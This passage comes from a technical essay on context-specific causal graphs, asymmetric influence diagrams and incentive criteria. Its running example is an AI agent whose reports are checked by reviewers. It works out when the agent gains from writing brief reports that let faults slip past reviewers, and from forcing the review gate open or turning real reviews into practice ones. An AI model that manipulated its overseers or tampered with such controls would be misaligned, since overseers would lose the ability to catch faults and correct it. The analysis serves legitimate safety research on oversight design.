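Rios and colleagues avoid testing every context separately because each test is another chance of error. But if the report matters only when three safeguards are all off, a model whose contexts fix at most two variables can't represent that dependence. The ordinary tests may already have removed the report from the list of possible parents, because they combine the evidence from all contexts, and the context with all three safeguards off is rare and adds little.

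### When the graph is already known

Often the overseer knows what could influence what and needs only the labels. Mokhtarian and colleagues show how to learn labels for control variables, the observed variables without parents. For each edge and each setting of the control variables, their algorithm tests whether the two ends are independent given that setting and all their other observed ancestors. If so, it adds the setting to the edge's label. It is certain to find a vacuous edge if two conditions hold:

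- Both ends of the edge are observed.
- If we removed the edge from the graph, some set of observed variables would d-separate its ends.

In the original review example, A → O meets both conditions because the report and the outcome have no other connection. In the version with error messages and an unrecorded fault, F → A fails the first condition, and A → O fails the second because no observed variable blocks the path A ← F → O. The algorithm therefore can't learn either of the labels that the effect formula needed. If the audit adds the fault to the records, the algorithm can learn both.

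The algorithm can also make the opposite error if a hidden cause cancels an effect. In the earlier case where the agent also saw error messages with an open gate, the halt rates after brief and full reports were almost equal. A test on any realistic number of records would find no difference, so the algorithm would label A → O as vacuous in the one context where the report matters.

### When nobody recorded the context

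When the logs contain the reports and outcomes but not the state of the gate, one approach is to divide the records into regimes (stretches in which the system behaves in one way) and learn a graph for each. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* explains that the results can get worse with more data, because the division is never perfect and, with enough records, the independence tests detect its mistakes and report them as dependences.

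The paper instead changes the independence test to allow three possible results: independent throughout, dependent throughout, or independent in some regimes and dependent in others. A second step determines which of these changes occur together. A standard algorithm then produces a graph for each combination. In one demonstration, the data covered a square grid of 10,000 points. One link existed only in the southern half and another only in the eastern half, and the method identified both links as changing without being given the halves.

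Learning from data which independences hold in each regime requires several assumptions. Regimes must follow a pattern, such as lasting for long stretches of time, and something outside the modelled variables must determine them. Mechanisms should change independently of one another, and effects must not cancel exactly within any regime. If mechanisms don't change independently, two regimes with different causal structures can have identical independences. This happens, for example, if Z influences both X and Y in one regime, while X influences Z and Z influences Y in the other.

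In simulations with linear models, the method raised few false alarms about changing links, while approaches that first divided the data got much worse on large datasets. The method helps most with about 1,000 records or more, and it detects links that appear or vanish but not links that only weaken. On time series, the combined graph of all links was unexpectedly poor, so the paper recommends running an ordinary algorithm as a check. The paper does not test the method on real data.

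As we saw, choosing at random which reviews use the logs makes effects easier to compute, but only if someone records the choice. If no one does, this method can't find separate regimes, because it needs a pattern and every stretch of reviews contains much the same mixture of open and sealed gates.

### Twenty reviews with an open gate

Now suppose every variable is recorded, including the gate, but the gate is open in only 2% of reviews. The agent writes full and brief reports equally often, without seeing the gate. Among 1,000 logged reviews, about 20 have an open gate, with about 10 of each kind of report.

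As before, the true halt rates with an open gate are 0.26 after a full report and 0.10 after a brief one. The standard error of the observed difference is

√(0.26 × 0.74 / 10 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 10) ≈ 0.17

A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction:

| Gate | Reviews with each report | True difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| sealed | 490 | 0 | ±0.055 |
| open | 10 | 0.16 | ±0.33 |

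When the gate is sealed, finding no difference rules out any effect much larger than five or six percentage points. When the gate is open, the margin of error is twice the size of the effect, so in about a quarter of such datasets, brief reports would lead to at least as many halts as full ones.

Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would detect the difference at the usual 5% level only about 3% of the time. The result would therefore be negative in about 97% of datasets if the report has this effect, and in about 99% if it has none. An auditor who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should put the chance of independence at about 51% after a negative result.

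Yet learning algorithms treat a negative result as independence. LPC would record "gate = open" as a context in which the report and the outcome are independent. BIC would usually favor the same conclusion, because separate halt rates for the two reports would improve the log-likelihood by only about 1 point on average, while the penalty for the extra parameter would be about 3.5. The average improvement would overtake the penalty at around 9,000 reviews, which is about as many as an overseer would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a significance test.

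Pooling the contexts doesn't help, because the average effect over all 1,000 reviews is 0.02 × 0.16 = 0.0032, about a ninth of its standard error.

Analyzing faults separately leaves even less data. Of the 20 reviews with an open gate, about four involve a fault, two with a full report and two with a brief one. Even the most extreme split, in which reviewers halt both runs with full reports and neither run with a brief one, would give a p-value of 0.33 on Fisher's test. Four such reviews therefore can't produce a significant result, even though brief reports do the most harm when there is a fault.

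An overseer can do better by reporting the interval instead of the verdict, or by deliberately opening the gate more often. Opening it on half of the 1,000 reviews would shrink the margin to ±0.07, but the agent's report would then influence many more reviews during data collection.

### Contexts that never occur

If none of the 1,000 reviews had an open gate, the records would contain no information about the report's effect when the gate is open. They would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 reviews have an open gate, assuming that future reviews resemble past ones.

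A scoring method may still return an answer when a row of the probability table has no records. Such a row adds nothing to the log-likelihood, but giving it its own parameter lowers the BIC. The best-scoring model therefore merges it with another row, and the merger can look just like an independence learned from data.

The old version of the agent shows how misleading this can be, because it wrote a brief report exactly when the gate was open. For each fault status, its records cover two rows of the table and leave two empty, and BIC is the same whichever observed row each empty row is grouped with. The true model is among the best-scoring ones, but so is a model in which only the fault and the gate affect the outcome, not the report. Hyttinen and colleagues discard a set of parents if a smaller set scores at least as well, so their method would reject the true model and drop either the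 report or the gate. An overseer should therefore check how many records each label is based on before relying on it.

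## Influence diagrams whose structure depends on context

In the review example, every variable has a value on every run, and a context can only switch off arrows. In many other decision problems, the context can also reduce a variable's possible values, make an option unavailable, prevent an observation, or remove a later decision. In the earlier variant with appeals, for example, the agent has no second decision to make on runs where the reviewer lets it continue. Decision analysts call such problems asymmetric. Demirer and Shenoy, in *Sequential Valuation Networks*, define a problem as asymmetric if some decision tree for it has fewer paths than there are combinations of values.

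### The reactor problem and its padding

The reactor problem is a standard example. This version follows Bielza and Shenoy's *A Comparison of Graphical Techniques for Asymmetric Decision Problems* (1999). A company can build an advanced reactor, a conventional one or neither. A conventional reactor earns $8 billion with probability 0.98 and otherwise loses $4 billion. An advanced one earns $12 billion with probability 0.66, but loses $6 billion in a limited accident (probability 0.244) and $10 billion in a major one (0.096). Before choosing, the company may pay $1 billion to test the advanced design, and the result is bad, good or excellent. After a bad result, the regulator forbids the advanced reactor. If the company skips the test, there is no test result and it can still choose any of the three options.

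Without a test, a conventional reactor is worth $7.76 billion on average and an advanced one about $5.5 billion. The test result is excellent 60% of the time, and an advanced reactor is then worth $10.043 billion. After any other result, the conventional reactor is still better. The best policy is therefore to test, and to build the advanced reactor only if the result is excellent. This policy is worth 0.6 × 10.043 + 0.4 × 7.76 − 1 = 8.13 billion dollars.

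The problem has five variables: the test, its result, the choice of reactor, and how each type of reactor would turn out. They have 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations of values, but the decision tree has only 21 paths. An ordinary influence diagram can't leave a variable out, so the modeller has to pad it. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy (2011), in *A review of representation issues and modeling challenges with influence diagrams*, show what this involves:

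- The result gets a fourth value, "no result", and the test becomes one of its parents. Of the 24 entries in the table for the result, 15 record only that there is a result if and only if there was a test.
- The advanced reactor stays on the list of options after a bad result, but with a utility so low that the company would never choose it. This requires an arrow from the test result to the advanced reactor's profit, although the result has no influence on the profit.

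Expanding the padded diagram into a tree gives 144 paths instead of 21. (The ban happens to make no difference here, since an advanced reactor would lose $7.2 billion on average after a bad result. The modeller still has to include it in case the profits change.)

Padding also hides a distinction that matters for oversight, because a context-specific independence in a padded diagram can mean either that an action makes no difference or that the action doesn't exist. In a padded diagram of the review with appeals, the agent chooses between "appeal" and "don't appeal" even when the reviewer has let it continue, and both options lead to the same outcome. Full and brief reports also lead to the same outcome as each other when the gate is sealed. But the agent does write a report in that case, so we can ask what would have happened if it had written a different one, whereas it has nothing to appeal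 when the reviewer lets it continue.

### Recording the asymmetry directly

Smith, Holtzman and Matheson (1993) kept the influence diagram but replaced the table inside each node with a distribution tree. A distribution tree resembles the tree-structured tables described earlier, but it can also list the options for a decision. In Bielza and Shenoy's account of the reactor problem, the tree for the building decision has two options after a bad test result and three in every other possible case. It omits impossible branches, such as a test without a result. The tree for the test result has a single branch for "no test", regardless of how the advanced reactor would turn out, which is a context-specific independence.

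Distribution trees make the penalty and its misleading arrow unnecessary, but they still need the value "no result". Two trees also record that a skipped test has no result, and Bielza and Shenoy warn that a modeller could make the two trees inconsistent.

Bielza and Shenoy also measured how much computation context-specific independence saves. They compared distribution trees with valuation networks, which list the permitted combinations of values but can't record that a variable is irrelevant in some context. Averaging over how a conventional reactor would turn out takes 3 arithmetic operations with distribution trees and 9 with a valuation network, because only the trees record that the outcome is irrelevant unless the company builds that reactor. For the advanced reactor, the counts are 39 and 80.

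Qi, Zhang and Poole (2013; first published in 1994), in *Solving Asymmetric Decision Problems with Influence Diagrams*, object that Smith, Holtzman and Matheson's algorithm still works out the best choice for situations that can't occur. In the padded reactor problem, the company could know any of eight things when it decides what to build (two test decisions times four results), but only four of them are possible. Qi and colleagues make two changes:

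1. They give each decision a framing function, which lists the available options for each thing the decision-maker might know.
2. They build a decision tree from the first decision forwards. At each step, they add only available options and situations with positive probability, and they calculate the probabilities from the influence diagram.

The method was tried on a problem in which someone can have a used car tested up to twice before deciding whether to buy it. It considers 12 situations for the purchase decision instead of 96, and 8 for the decision about the second test instead of 16. In six of those eight, only one option is available. This saves calculation but doesn't reduce the padding in the probability tables.

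*Representing and Solving Asymmetric Bayesian Decision Problems* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2013; first published in 2000) puts the asymmetry in the diagram itself. In its asymmetric influence diagrams, a node or an arrow into a decision can have a label that gives the condition under which it is present. For the reactor problem, we would label the arrow from the test result to the building decision "test done", and draw it dashed to show that the result restricts the options. The arrow from the test to the result would mean only that the test determines whether the company sees the result. The table for the result then needs nine entries instead of 24. A label can be any logical condition, such as "A or B", so it can describe an event that isn't a context.

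To solve the diagram, the algorithm takes the earliest variable that appears in a label and makes a smaller diagram for each of that variable's values. It repeats this until no labels remain, then solves the resulting ordinary diagrams from the last decisions back to the first.

Some padding can remain, because removing a node also removes everything downstream of it. In Nielsen and Jensen's main example, a man on a date chooses either a film or a menu, and his satisfaction depends on whichever he chooses. One of the two is always absent, so the rule would always remove his satisfaction too. Nielsen and Jensen therefore add a "no decision" value to both choices.

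Jensen, Nielsen and Shenoy (2006), in *Sequential influence diagrams*, superimpose two diagrams. Solid arrows show what influences probabilities and utilities, as usual, and dashed arrows show what happens next. Each dashed arrow can carry a condition. In the reactor problem, a dashed arrow marked "test" leads to the result and then to the building decision. Another marked "no test" leads straight to the building decision, so no variable needs an extra value to represent a missing result.

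Sequential influence diagrams can also leave the order of events open. Suppose a doctor can run a blood test and a urine test for diabetes in either order. An ordinary diagram needs a "first test" decision and a "second test" decision, each with three options and a result with five possible values. A sequential diagram groups two yes-or-no decisions with their results, and the solution includes the best order. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that a probability table still assumes that all of a variable's parents can exist together. Where they can't, the modeller has to add an artificial value or duplicate the variable.

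Bielza and Shenoy concluded in 1999 that none of the four techniques they compared was best in every respect. In *Decision analysis networks*, Díez, Luque and colleagues (2014) wrote that virtually all real problems are asymmetric, but that nobody had built a real-world application with any of the existing formalisms for them. They developed their own formalism while working on how to determine the stage of a lung cancer. In a decision analysis network, an arrow can carry restrictions (pairs of values that can't occur together) and revelation conditions (values of one variable that make another known). In a later version of the paper, Bermejo, Díez Vegas and Luque Gallego (2018) report that splitting such a network into symmetric ones is much more efficient than expanding it into a decision tree.

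The counts of operations and situations above don't predict running times on current software. Most recent solvers convert the diagram into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, according to *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026).

### Games

The same trade-off between diagrams and trees arises when several agents make decisions. A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) assigns each decision and each utility to an agent. *Putting MAIDs in Context* (Crowley, 2004) compares MAIDs with game trees and finds that either can be far smaller than the other.

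The diagram is much smaller than the game tree when every player moves in every round. In a race with three drivers, three rounds and a choice of three cars, the tree has 3¹⁸ leaves, or about 390 million, while the diagram has 5,184 table entries. Crowley's count of 459 entries is too low because it uses 5 × 3 rows for a table with five three-valued parents, which actually has 3⁵ rows.

A game tree is more compact than an influence diagram when earlier moves determine whether later ones happen. In a centipede game, two players take turns and either can end the game on their turn. With six moves there are only seven possible endings, but the diagram's table for the last payoff has 64 rows, nearly all of them for moves after the game is over. Crowley suggests replacing this table with a tree-structured one, which needs seven leaves for each possible payoff. This would keep the diagram's main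 computational advantage, which is showing how to divide a game into parts and solve them one at a time. Crowley left measuring the speed for future work.

### Contexts the agent knows when it decides

A decision can also exist in every context but make no difference in some of them. *A New Method for tackling Asymmetric Decision Problems* (Thwaites and Smith, 2015) gives a medical example. A doctor chooses a treatment, sees how the patient responds, and then decides how to continue. If the patient doesn't respond, their health will be poor whatever the doctor does next. Thwaites and Smith represent the problem with a chain event graph, which merges nodes of a staged tree when everything that can follow them is the same. The simplified graph has no second decision for patients who don't respond. They point out that nobody could deduce this from the ordinary influence diagram.

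The doctor can act on this independence because she sees the patient's response before making the second decision. In the review example, the report makes no difference when the gate is sealed, but the agent can take advantage of this only if it knows the gate's position. The optimal policy depends on whether there is an arrow from the gate to the report:

- If the agent can't see the gate, it should always write a brief report, for the expected utility of 0.772 calculated earlier.
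- If the agent can see the gate, it gets 0.74 from either report when the gate is sealed, so it is indifferent. When the gate is open, it gets 0.90 from a brief report and 0.74 from a full one, so it should write a brief report.

Seeing the gate doesn't benefit this agent, because 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.90 is again 0.772. But it makes the agent's behaviour less predictable, because when the gate is sealed, writing full reports, writing brief ones and tossing a coin are all optimal.

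A small change to the agent's utility removes the indifference. Suppose the agent gets a bonus b for a full report, perhaps because users rate full reports more highly. Let q be the probability, given what the agent knows, that the gate is open. If the agent knows nothing about the fault, a brief report raises its chance of continuing by 0.16q but forfeits the bonus, so it should write a brief report when 0.16q is greater than b.

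An agent that can't see the gate has q = 0.2, so any bonus above 0.032 makes it write full reports. An agent that sees that the gate is open has q = 1 and needs a bonus above 0.16. With a bonus of 0.04, the first agent always writes full reports and the second writes a brief one whenever the gate is open.

The agent might also know whether there is a fault. If it does, but can't see the gate, a brief report raises its chance of continuing by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 when there is a fault and by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 when there isn't. With the same bonus of 0.04, the optimal policies are these:

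| What the agent sees | When it writes a brief report | Its expected utility | Share of faulty runs that reviewers halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | never | 0.780 | 90% |
| the gate | when the gate is open | 0.804 | 78% |
| the fault | when there is a fault | 0.796 | 78% |
| both | when the gate is open | 0.804 | 78% |

Hiding the gate from the agent isn't enough if the agent can see the fault, because knowing about either one makes it worthwhile for the agent to write brief reports on the runs where such reports let faults through.

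Sealing the gate more often also affects these agents differently. If the gate is sealed 99% of the time, a bonus of just over 0.0016 is enough for an agent that sees neither the gate nor the fault. An agent that sees only the gate still needs a bonus of more than 0.16, because it knows when the gate is open.

Whether the agent knows the context can vary from run to run. Suppose a status page shows the gate's position but loads, at random, on only half of runs. In an ordinary influence diagram, the modeller would have to add a variable for what the agent reads, with "no reading" as one of its values. A decision analysis network can use a revelation condition instead, because Díez and colleagues allow a chance event to make another variable known. With a bonus of 0.04 and no information about the fault, the agent writes a brief report only when the page loads and shows an open gate. This happens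 on 10% of runs, and reviewers halt 84% of faulty runs.

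## Incentives when influence exists only in some contexts

The agent's incentive to influence the reviewers, like its best report in the previous section, depends on what it knows about the gate. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, defines several kinds of incentive in diagrams with one decision and gives graphical criteria for them, which are tests that need only the diagram, not the probabilities. The chapter "Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact" in Carey's *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024) extends this work and adds another kind of incentive.

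### Value of control and response incentives

A variable X has positive value of control if the agent could get more utility by choosing X's structural function as well as its own policy:

max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U with g in place of X's function]

Here π is the agent's policy, U is its total utility, and g can depend only on X's parents and X's exogenous variable. In the review example, the agent can get at most 0.772. If it could also control the gate, it would hold the gate open and get 0.90. If it could prevent all faults, it would get 0.91. The gate and the fault therefore both have positive value of control, although the agent can influence neither.

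For this reason, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) argues that value of control overstates the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour. Judged by value of control, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way to do so.

A response incentive concerns influence in the other direction, from the environment to the decision. X has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on X would change the decision for at least one setting of the exogenous variables. For example, if the agent can see the gate and gets a bonus of 0.04 for a full report, the only optimal policy is to write a brief report exactly when the gate is open, so the gate has a response incentive. Without the bonus, always writing a brief report is also optimal, so the gate has no response incentive.

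Both criteria start by removing observations that can't improve the decision. An observation is nonrequisite if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision. Deleting the arrows from nonrequisite observations to the decision gives the minimal reduction of the diagram. Value of control for a variable X requires a directed path from X to a utility node in this reduced graph, and a response incentive on X requires a directed path from X to the decision.

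Everitt and colleagues apply this to a model that predicts students' university grades from their high school and gender. In their example, race influences which high school a student attends, and the high school influences the grade through the quality of education. Gender has no effect on the grade, so it is nonrequisite, and the model can have a response incentive on race but not on gender. Withholding the high school from the model removes the incentive on race.

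A path from X to utility can also pass through the agent's decision. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) distinguishes these cases, where controlling X would give the agent better information, from cases where controlling X would affect utility directly. If the agent reads the gate's position from a status page, it may value control of the page only because it could make the page more accurate.

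### Instrumental control and impact incentives

An instrumental control incentive requires that the agent can influence X and that this influence matters to its utility. Everitt and colleagues define it using a nested counterfactual. Let X_d be the value X would have taken if the decision had been d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X in a decision context pa if, for every optimal policy,

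E[U with X set to X_d | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

A decision context is a context that fixes the value of everything the agent observes. The definition doesn't specify d, but Carey and colleagues' earlier version requires the inequality to hold for some alternative decision, so we read this one the same way.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the formula by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy influences the world only through X, and the other influences it in every other way. If the first copy affects utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

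An agent can have such an incentive without acting on it. Suppose the agent can't see the gate or the fault and gets the bonus of 0.04 for a full report. Its best choice is a full report, worth 0.78, rather than a brief one, worth 0.772. With two copies of the decision, it could get 0.812 by collecting the bonus for a full report while the reviewer received a brief one. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the outcome, even though it writes the report that overseers want.

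Carey's impact incentive also covers side effects. It compares optimal policies with a chosen baseline policy, using a measure of distance between values of X. There is an impact incentive if, under every optimal policy, X ends up further than some threshold from its baseline value for at least one setting of the exogenous variables. For example, a brief report might leave less material for a later audit that has no bearing on the agent's utility. An agent whose only optimal policy is to write brief reports then has an impact incentive on the audit, relative to a baseline of full reports, but no instrumental control incentive on it. (As printed, the definition covers only variables that the decision can't influence. This must be a slip, since the accompanying theorem requires the opposite.)

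The criteria for the four concepts are:

| Concept | The diagram admits it on X if and only if |
|---|---|
| value of control | the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node |
| response incentive | the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision |
| instrumental control incentive | the diagram has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node |
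| impact incentive | X and some utility node are both descendants of the decision |

### What the agent sees

The definition of an instrumental control incentive is relative to what the agent observes, so the same system can have the incentive on some runs and not on others. In the original review example, without a bonus, the agent's expected utility is:

| What the agent sees | Full report | Brief report | Gain from a brief report |
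|---|---|---|---|
| "sealed" | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| "open" | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| neither | 0.74 | 0.772 | 0.032 |

The report affects utility only through the outcome, so the last column also measures the incentive on the outcome. An agent that sees that the gate is sealed has no incentive on the outcome.

If the agent can't see the gate, we can't ask whether it has an incentive when the gate is sealed, because it makes the same decision on every run. The expected gain from a brief report is 0.032, so the agent writes brief reports on sealed runs too. A sensor that is sometimes wrong gives an intermediate result. When a sensor that is right 95% of the time shows "sealed", the chance that the gate is open is 0.01/0.77, or about 1.3%, and the expected gain from a brief report is about 0.002.

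Averaging over contexts the agent can't distinguish can also hide influence completely. Suppose a brief report behind a sealed gate annoyed reviewers and raised the chance of a halt from 0.26 to 0.30. Over all runs, the extra halts (0.8 × 0.04) would exactly offset the halts avoided with an open gate (0.2 × 0.16). An agent that couldn't see the gate would have no instrumental control incentive on the outcome, while one that could see it would have an incentive in both contexts.

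These figures describe an optimal agent. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, is designed to test whether real models respond to such differences. Two of its variants permit the same action, but the action helps with the task in only one of them. A similar test for reviews would keep the instructions fixed and compare the reports an agent writes when it sees a sealed gate with those it writes when it sees an open one. It would also need a small bonus for full reports, because otherwise an optimal agent might write brief reports in both cases.

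### What completeness means, and how it fails

Each criterion in the table above is sound and complete for diagrams with one decision. Soundness means that if a diagram fails the criterion, no model that fits the diagram has the incentive. Completeness means that if the diagram meets the criterion, and so "admits" the incentive, at least one such model has it. A diagram can admit an incentive even if the system under study and most other models that fit the diagram don't have it. Carey notes that it is still an open question how often admitted incentives are present.

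To prove completeness for instrumental control, both Carey and Everitt and colleagues need one suitable model for each diagram with the required path. In Carey's model, every variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the agent chooses 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under a decision of 0, utility would fall from 1 to 0. Applied to the review diagram, this model has reviewers do whatever the report recommends, regardless of the fault or the gate.

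That model contradicts our knowledge that reviewers ignore the report when the gate is sealed. As with do-calculus, known context-specific independences only exclude models, so the criteria stay sound. But completeness can fail, because we may have excluded every model with the incentive.

In the review example, some models with the incentive remain, such as one where reviewers follow the report only when the gate is open. To exclude all of them, suppose that reviews with an open gate are practice reviews. The reviewer reads the report and decides, but the decision has no effect on the agent, which continues regardless. In real reviews, the gate is sealed and the reviewer uses the logs. The gate now has an arrow to U as well as to O. There are two vacuous edges:

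- A → O, when the gate is sealed
- O → U, when the gate is open

The path A → O → U is still in the diagram, so the criterion admits an instrumental control incentive on the outcome. Yet no model with these two vacuous edges has one. The report can sway only practice reviews, and only real reviews matter to the agent. As in the airlock example, the criterion fails because it checks the edges of a path one at a time. (Everitt, Fox and colleagues list counterfactual oracles, which rely on a similar arrangement, among the methods that remove instrumental control incentives.)

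### A test that uses the contexts

We can recover the right answer by checking each context separately. The following test seems to be new, though it is built from known results.

Take a diagram with one decision D and a set C of chance variables, none of which is a descendant of D. For each combination of values c that can occur, draw the context-specific graph by deleting the edges that are vacuous when C = c. **If none of these graphs contains a directed path from D through X to a utility node, there is no instrumental control incentive on X in any decision context.**

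In this test, an edge counts as vacuous only if changing the parent at its tail never changes the result of the structural function at its head, whatever the values of the exogenous variable and the other parents outside C.

The proof applies the soundness argument of Everitt and colleagues to one run at a time. Any policy and any setting of the exogenous variables together determine a run, on which C has some value c. We need to show that replacing X by X_d does not change the run's utility.

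1. If X is not a descendant of D, then X_d is the value X already has, and nothing changes. From here on, suppose X is a descendant of D.
2. C keeps the value c throughout. Changing D can't affect C, by assumption. Changing X can't affect it either, because any descendant of X is also a descendant of D.
3. While C = c, each structural function ignores the parents whose edges we deleted. A change to D or X can therefore spread only along the arrows of the graph for c.
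4. That graph lacks either a directed path from D to X or one from X to any utility node, since otherwise we could join the two. If there is no path from D to X, then X_d is the value X already has. If there is no path from X to a utility node, changing X doesn't affect utility.

Utility is therefore the same on every run. The two expectations in the definition average over the same runs, so they are equal in every decision context and under every policy, including the optimal ones.

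In the example with practice reviews, the graph for a sealed gate has no edge A → O and the graph for an open gate has no edge O → U, so the test rules out an incentive on the outcome. In the original review example, the graph for an open gate still contains A → O → U, and the test correctly does not rule out the incentive.

In a particular decision context, we need to check only the values of C that are possible given what the agent observes. If the agent sees that the gate is sealed, we check only the sealed graph and find no incentive on the outcome. With the unreliable sensor, a reading of "sealed" leaves both positions possible, so we have to check both graphs.

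The proof also works for events that aren't contexts, if the decision can't influence whether they occur. An example is a suspicion score of at least 10, when the score is settled before the agent writes its report.

### When the test is complete

The test is complete as well as sound if the variables in C have no parents, the vacuous edges depend only on C, and the labels include every context they imply. To see why, suppose that the graph for some c contains a directed path from D through X to a utility node. We can adapt the copying model to fit the labels by making each variable on the path copy the one before it when its parents in C have the values they have in c, and equal 0 otherwise. All variables outside the path and C are 0.

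When the agent's observations are compatible with c, its only optimal decision is 1, because there is a positive probability that utility equals the decision, and otherwise utility is 0. If X is replaced by the value it would take under a decision of 0, utility is always 0. The model therefore has an instrumental control incentive on X.

In other settings, the test may fail to rule out an incentive that can't exist. This happens, for instance, if we leave the gate out of C in the example with practice reviews. Adding variables to C can fix such failures, but the number of graphs to check grows exponentially.

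### Intent and side effects

The proof also rules out intent, in a sense Carey takes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and from Ward and colleagues. Roughly, an agent that chooses one policy over a worse one intends to influence X if the worse policy would have done just as well had X been guaranteed to turn out as it does under the chosen policy. If replacing X's value with the value it would have under another decision doesn't change utility on any run, this guarantee can't help the worse policy.

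But intent depends on the agent's beliefs, so the model we test must represent them. When the gate is sealed, an agent that wrongly believes reviewers read its report may intend to sway them, even though it has no instrumental control incentive in that context.

We can't check impact incentives one context at a time in the same way. Suppose the later audit uses the agent's report only when the gate was sealed. No context-specific graph has both the audit and the agent's utility downstream of the report. But an agent that can't see the gate will always write brief reports, because brevity increases its utility when the gate is open, and this leaves less material for the audits of sealed runs. The agent therefore has an impact incentive on the audit that doesn't appear in any context-specific graph. If the agent could see the gate, it would have no reason to prefer a brief report on sealed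 runs, and the impact incentive would disappear.

### Why the labels must describe mechanisms

The test can give wrong answers if the labels come only from frequencies. An agent that sees an open gate gains 0.16 from a brief report, but an analyst using the old agent's records might conclude that there is no incentive on the outcome. In those records, the agent always gave the same report for a given gate position, so the analyst might label A → O as vacuous in both contexts.

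Even the correct probabilities aren't enough to show whether one variable influences another. Suppose a coin toss assigns each case to one of two reviewers, and writing a brief report instead of a full one reverses the assignment. The system then sends the file to the assigned reviewer, and the agent's utility is 1 if the file reaches the right person. Each reviewer gets half the cases after either kind of report, so the arrow from the report to the assignment is vacuous under Boutilier and colleagues' probabilistic definition. Deleting it leaves no path from the report to utility.

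But if we keep the actual assignment and send the file where it would have gone after the other kind of report, it always reaches the wrong reviewer, and utility falls from 1 to 0. By definition, there is an instrumental control incentive on where the file goes. The agent can't exploit it, because both reports are worth 1, but the test with probability-based labels is still wrong.

Mokhtarian and colleagues use the stronger condition that the test needs. In a model that fits their labels, a variable "is no longer a function of" the labelled parent when the control variables have the labelled values. The condition must hold even for combinations of values that never occur in practice, because the definition of the incentive covers decisions that the agent may never make. The condition also lets us delete several vacuous edges at once, which was not safe with the old agent's records.

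Published labels also need checking before use, because their meaning varies. Labels usually list the contexts in which an edge is inactive, but Günther and colleagues describe a labelled graph whose labels list the contexts in which it is active. They take the labels from descriptive graphs, so a context may be missing from a label only because the cause never took the values that matter in that context.

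### Related results

The closest published result is Mokhtarian and colleagues' theorem on computing causal effects. It also checks one graph per context, but it requires the context variables to be observed and to have no parents. Analyzing incentives doesn't require estimating anything from recorded data, so the context variables can be hidden and can have parents, as long as the decision can't influence them.

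Rabel and colleagues prove that, within a context, a variable depends only on the exogenous variables of its ancestors in that context's descriptive graph. This result is close to step 3 of the proof. But such a graph can omit an edge that an untried decision would activate.

The papers on incentives acknowledge the gap but do not fill it. Everitt and colleagues write that causal diagrams "struggle to express dynamically changing causal relationships". Carey suggests that a probability tree may sometimes describe the world better than a fixed graph, but leaves graphical criteria for such trees to future work.

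### When the agent can change the context

The requirement that the decision can't influence the context is essential. In an earlier example, reviewers halted 30% of the time with a sealed gate and 10% with an open one, whatever the report contained. Suppose now that the report causes the gate to be sealed 90% of the time if it is brief and 10% of the time if it is full. A full report then reduces the chance of a halt from 28% to 12%, because it usually leaves the gate open. Checking each gate position separately would miss this incentive, because the report has no path to the outcome once the gate is fixed.

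If the agent in the original review example can also force the gate open as part of its decision, doing so with a brief report raises its expected utility from 0.772 to 0.90. The gate already had a value of control of 0.128, but the agent now has an instrumental control incentive on the gate because it can influence it. If the gate took the position it would have had without the agent's interference, expected utility would fall back to 0.772.

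Making the gate more reliable strengthens this incentive:

| How often the gate is normally sealed | Gain from a brief report | Further gain from forcing the gate open |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.032 | 0.128 |
| 99% | 0.0016 | 0.1584 |

The two gains always add up to 0.16. As engineers seal the gate more often, the agent has less to gain from its choice of report and more to gain from tampering with the gate.

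The agent might also see the gate before deciding whether to force it. We then need two variables, one for the gate's position beforehand and one for its position during the review. An agent that sees a sealed gate gains nothing from a brief report alone, but gains 0.16 if it also forces the gate. The position beforehand satisfies the test's requirement, but fixing it doesn't make A → O vacuous, because the agent can still open the gate. Fixing the position during the review as sealed does make the edge vacuous, but that variable fails the requirement because the decision influences it.

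Practice reviews create a similar problem. If the agent's utility is 0.74 in a real review and 1 in a practice review, its average utility is 0.792 when 20% of reviews are practice reviews. An agent that could turn every review into a practice review would get 1. It would therefore have a strong incentive to influence whether the reviewer's decision counted, even though it would have no incentive to influence the decision itself.

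Sometimes the agent changes the context in one decision and takes advantage of it in another. Carey illustrates this with a two-digit combination lock. The second digit matters only if the first is correct, so the incentive at the second decision depends on the policy at the first. Similarly, an agent might first choose whether to seal the gate, force it open or leave it alone, and later write its report. If it has sealed the gate, it has no incentive to influence the outcome through the report. But every optimal policy forces the gate open, and the agent then has that incentive.

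Carey shows that the single-decision criteria can still rule out incentives in such problems if we treat every other decision as a chance variable. When we analyse the report, we therefore treat the earlier choice about the gate as part of the background and can use the refined test. We have to analyse the choice about the gate separately, and that analysis includes the path from the decision through the gate to utility.

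Contexts that the agent can influence are likely to be common. Rabel and colleagues note that in technical systems such as satellites, many actions are available only in certain states, and the state usually changes in response to sensory input. A software agent with broad permissions may be able to change such a state by editing a configuration file. Before relying on the test, an overseer therefore has to establish that the agent cannot influence the gate, even through actions that nobody thought to review.

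## Oversight designs that rely on an AI's action not mattering

Some safety proposals deliberately create a context-specific independence. The designer arranges for an AI's action to have no effect on something important in a certain context, then trains or stops the AI in that context. The gate in the review example is a simple case. Counterfactual oracles and schemes for shutting an agent down are better-known examples.

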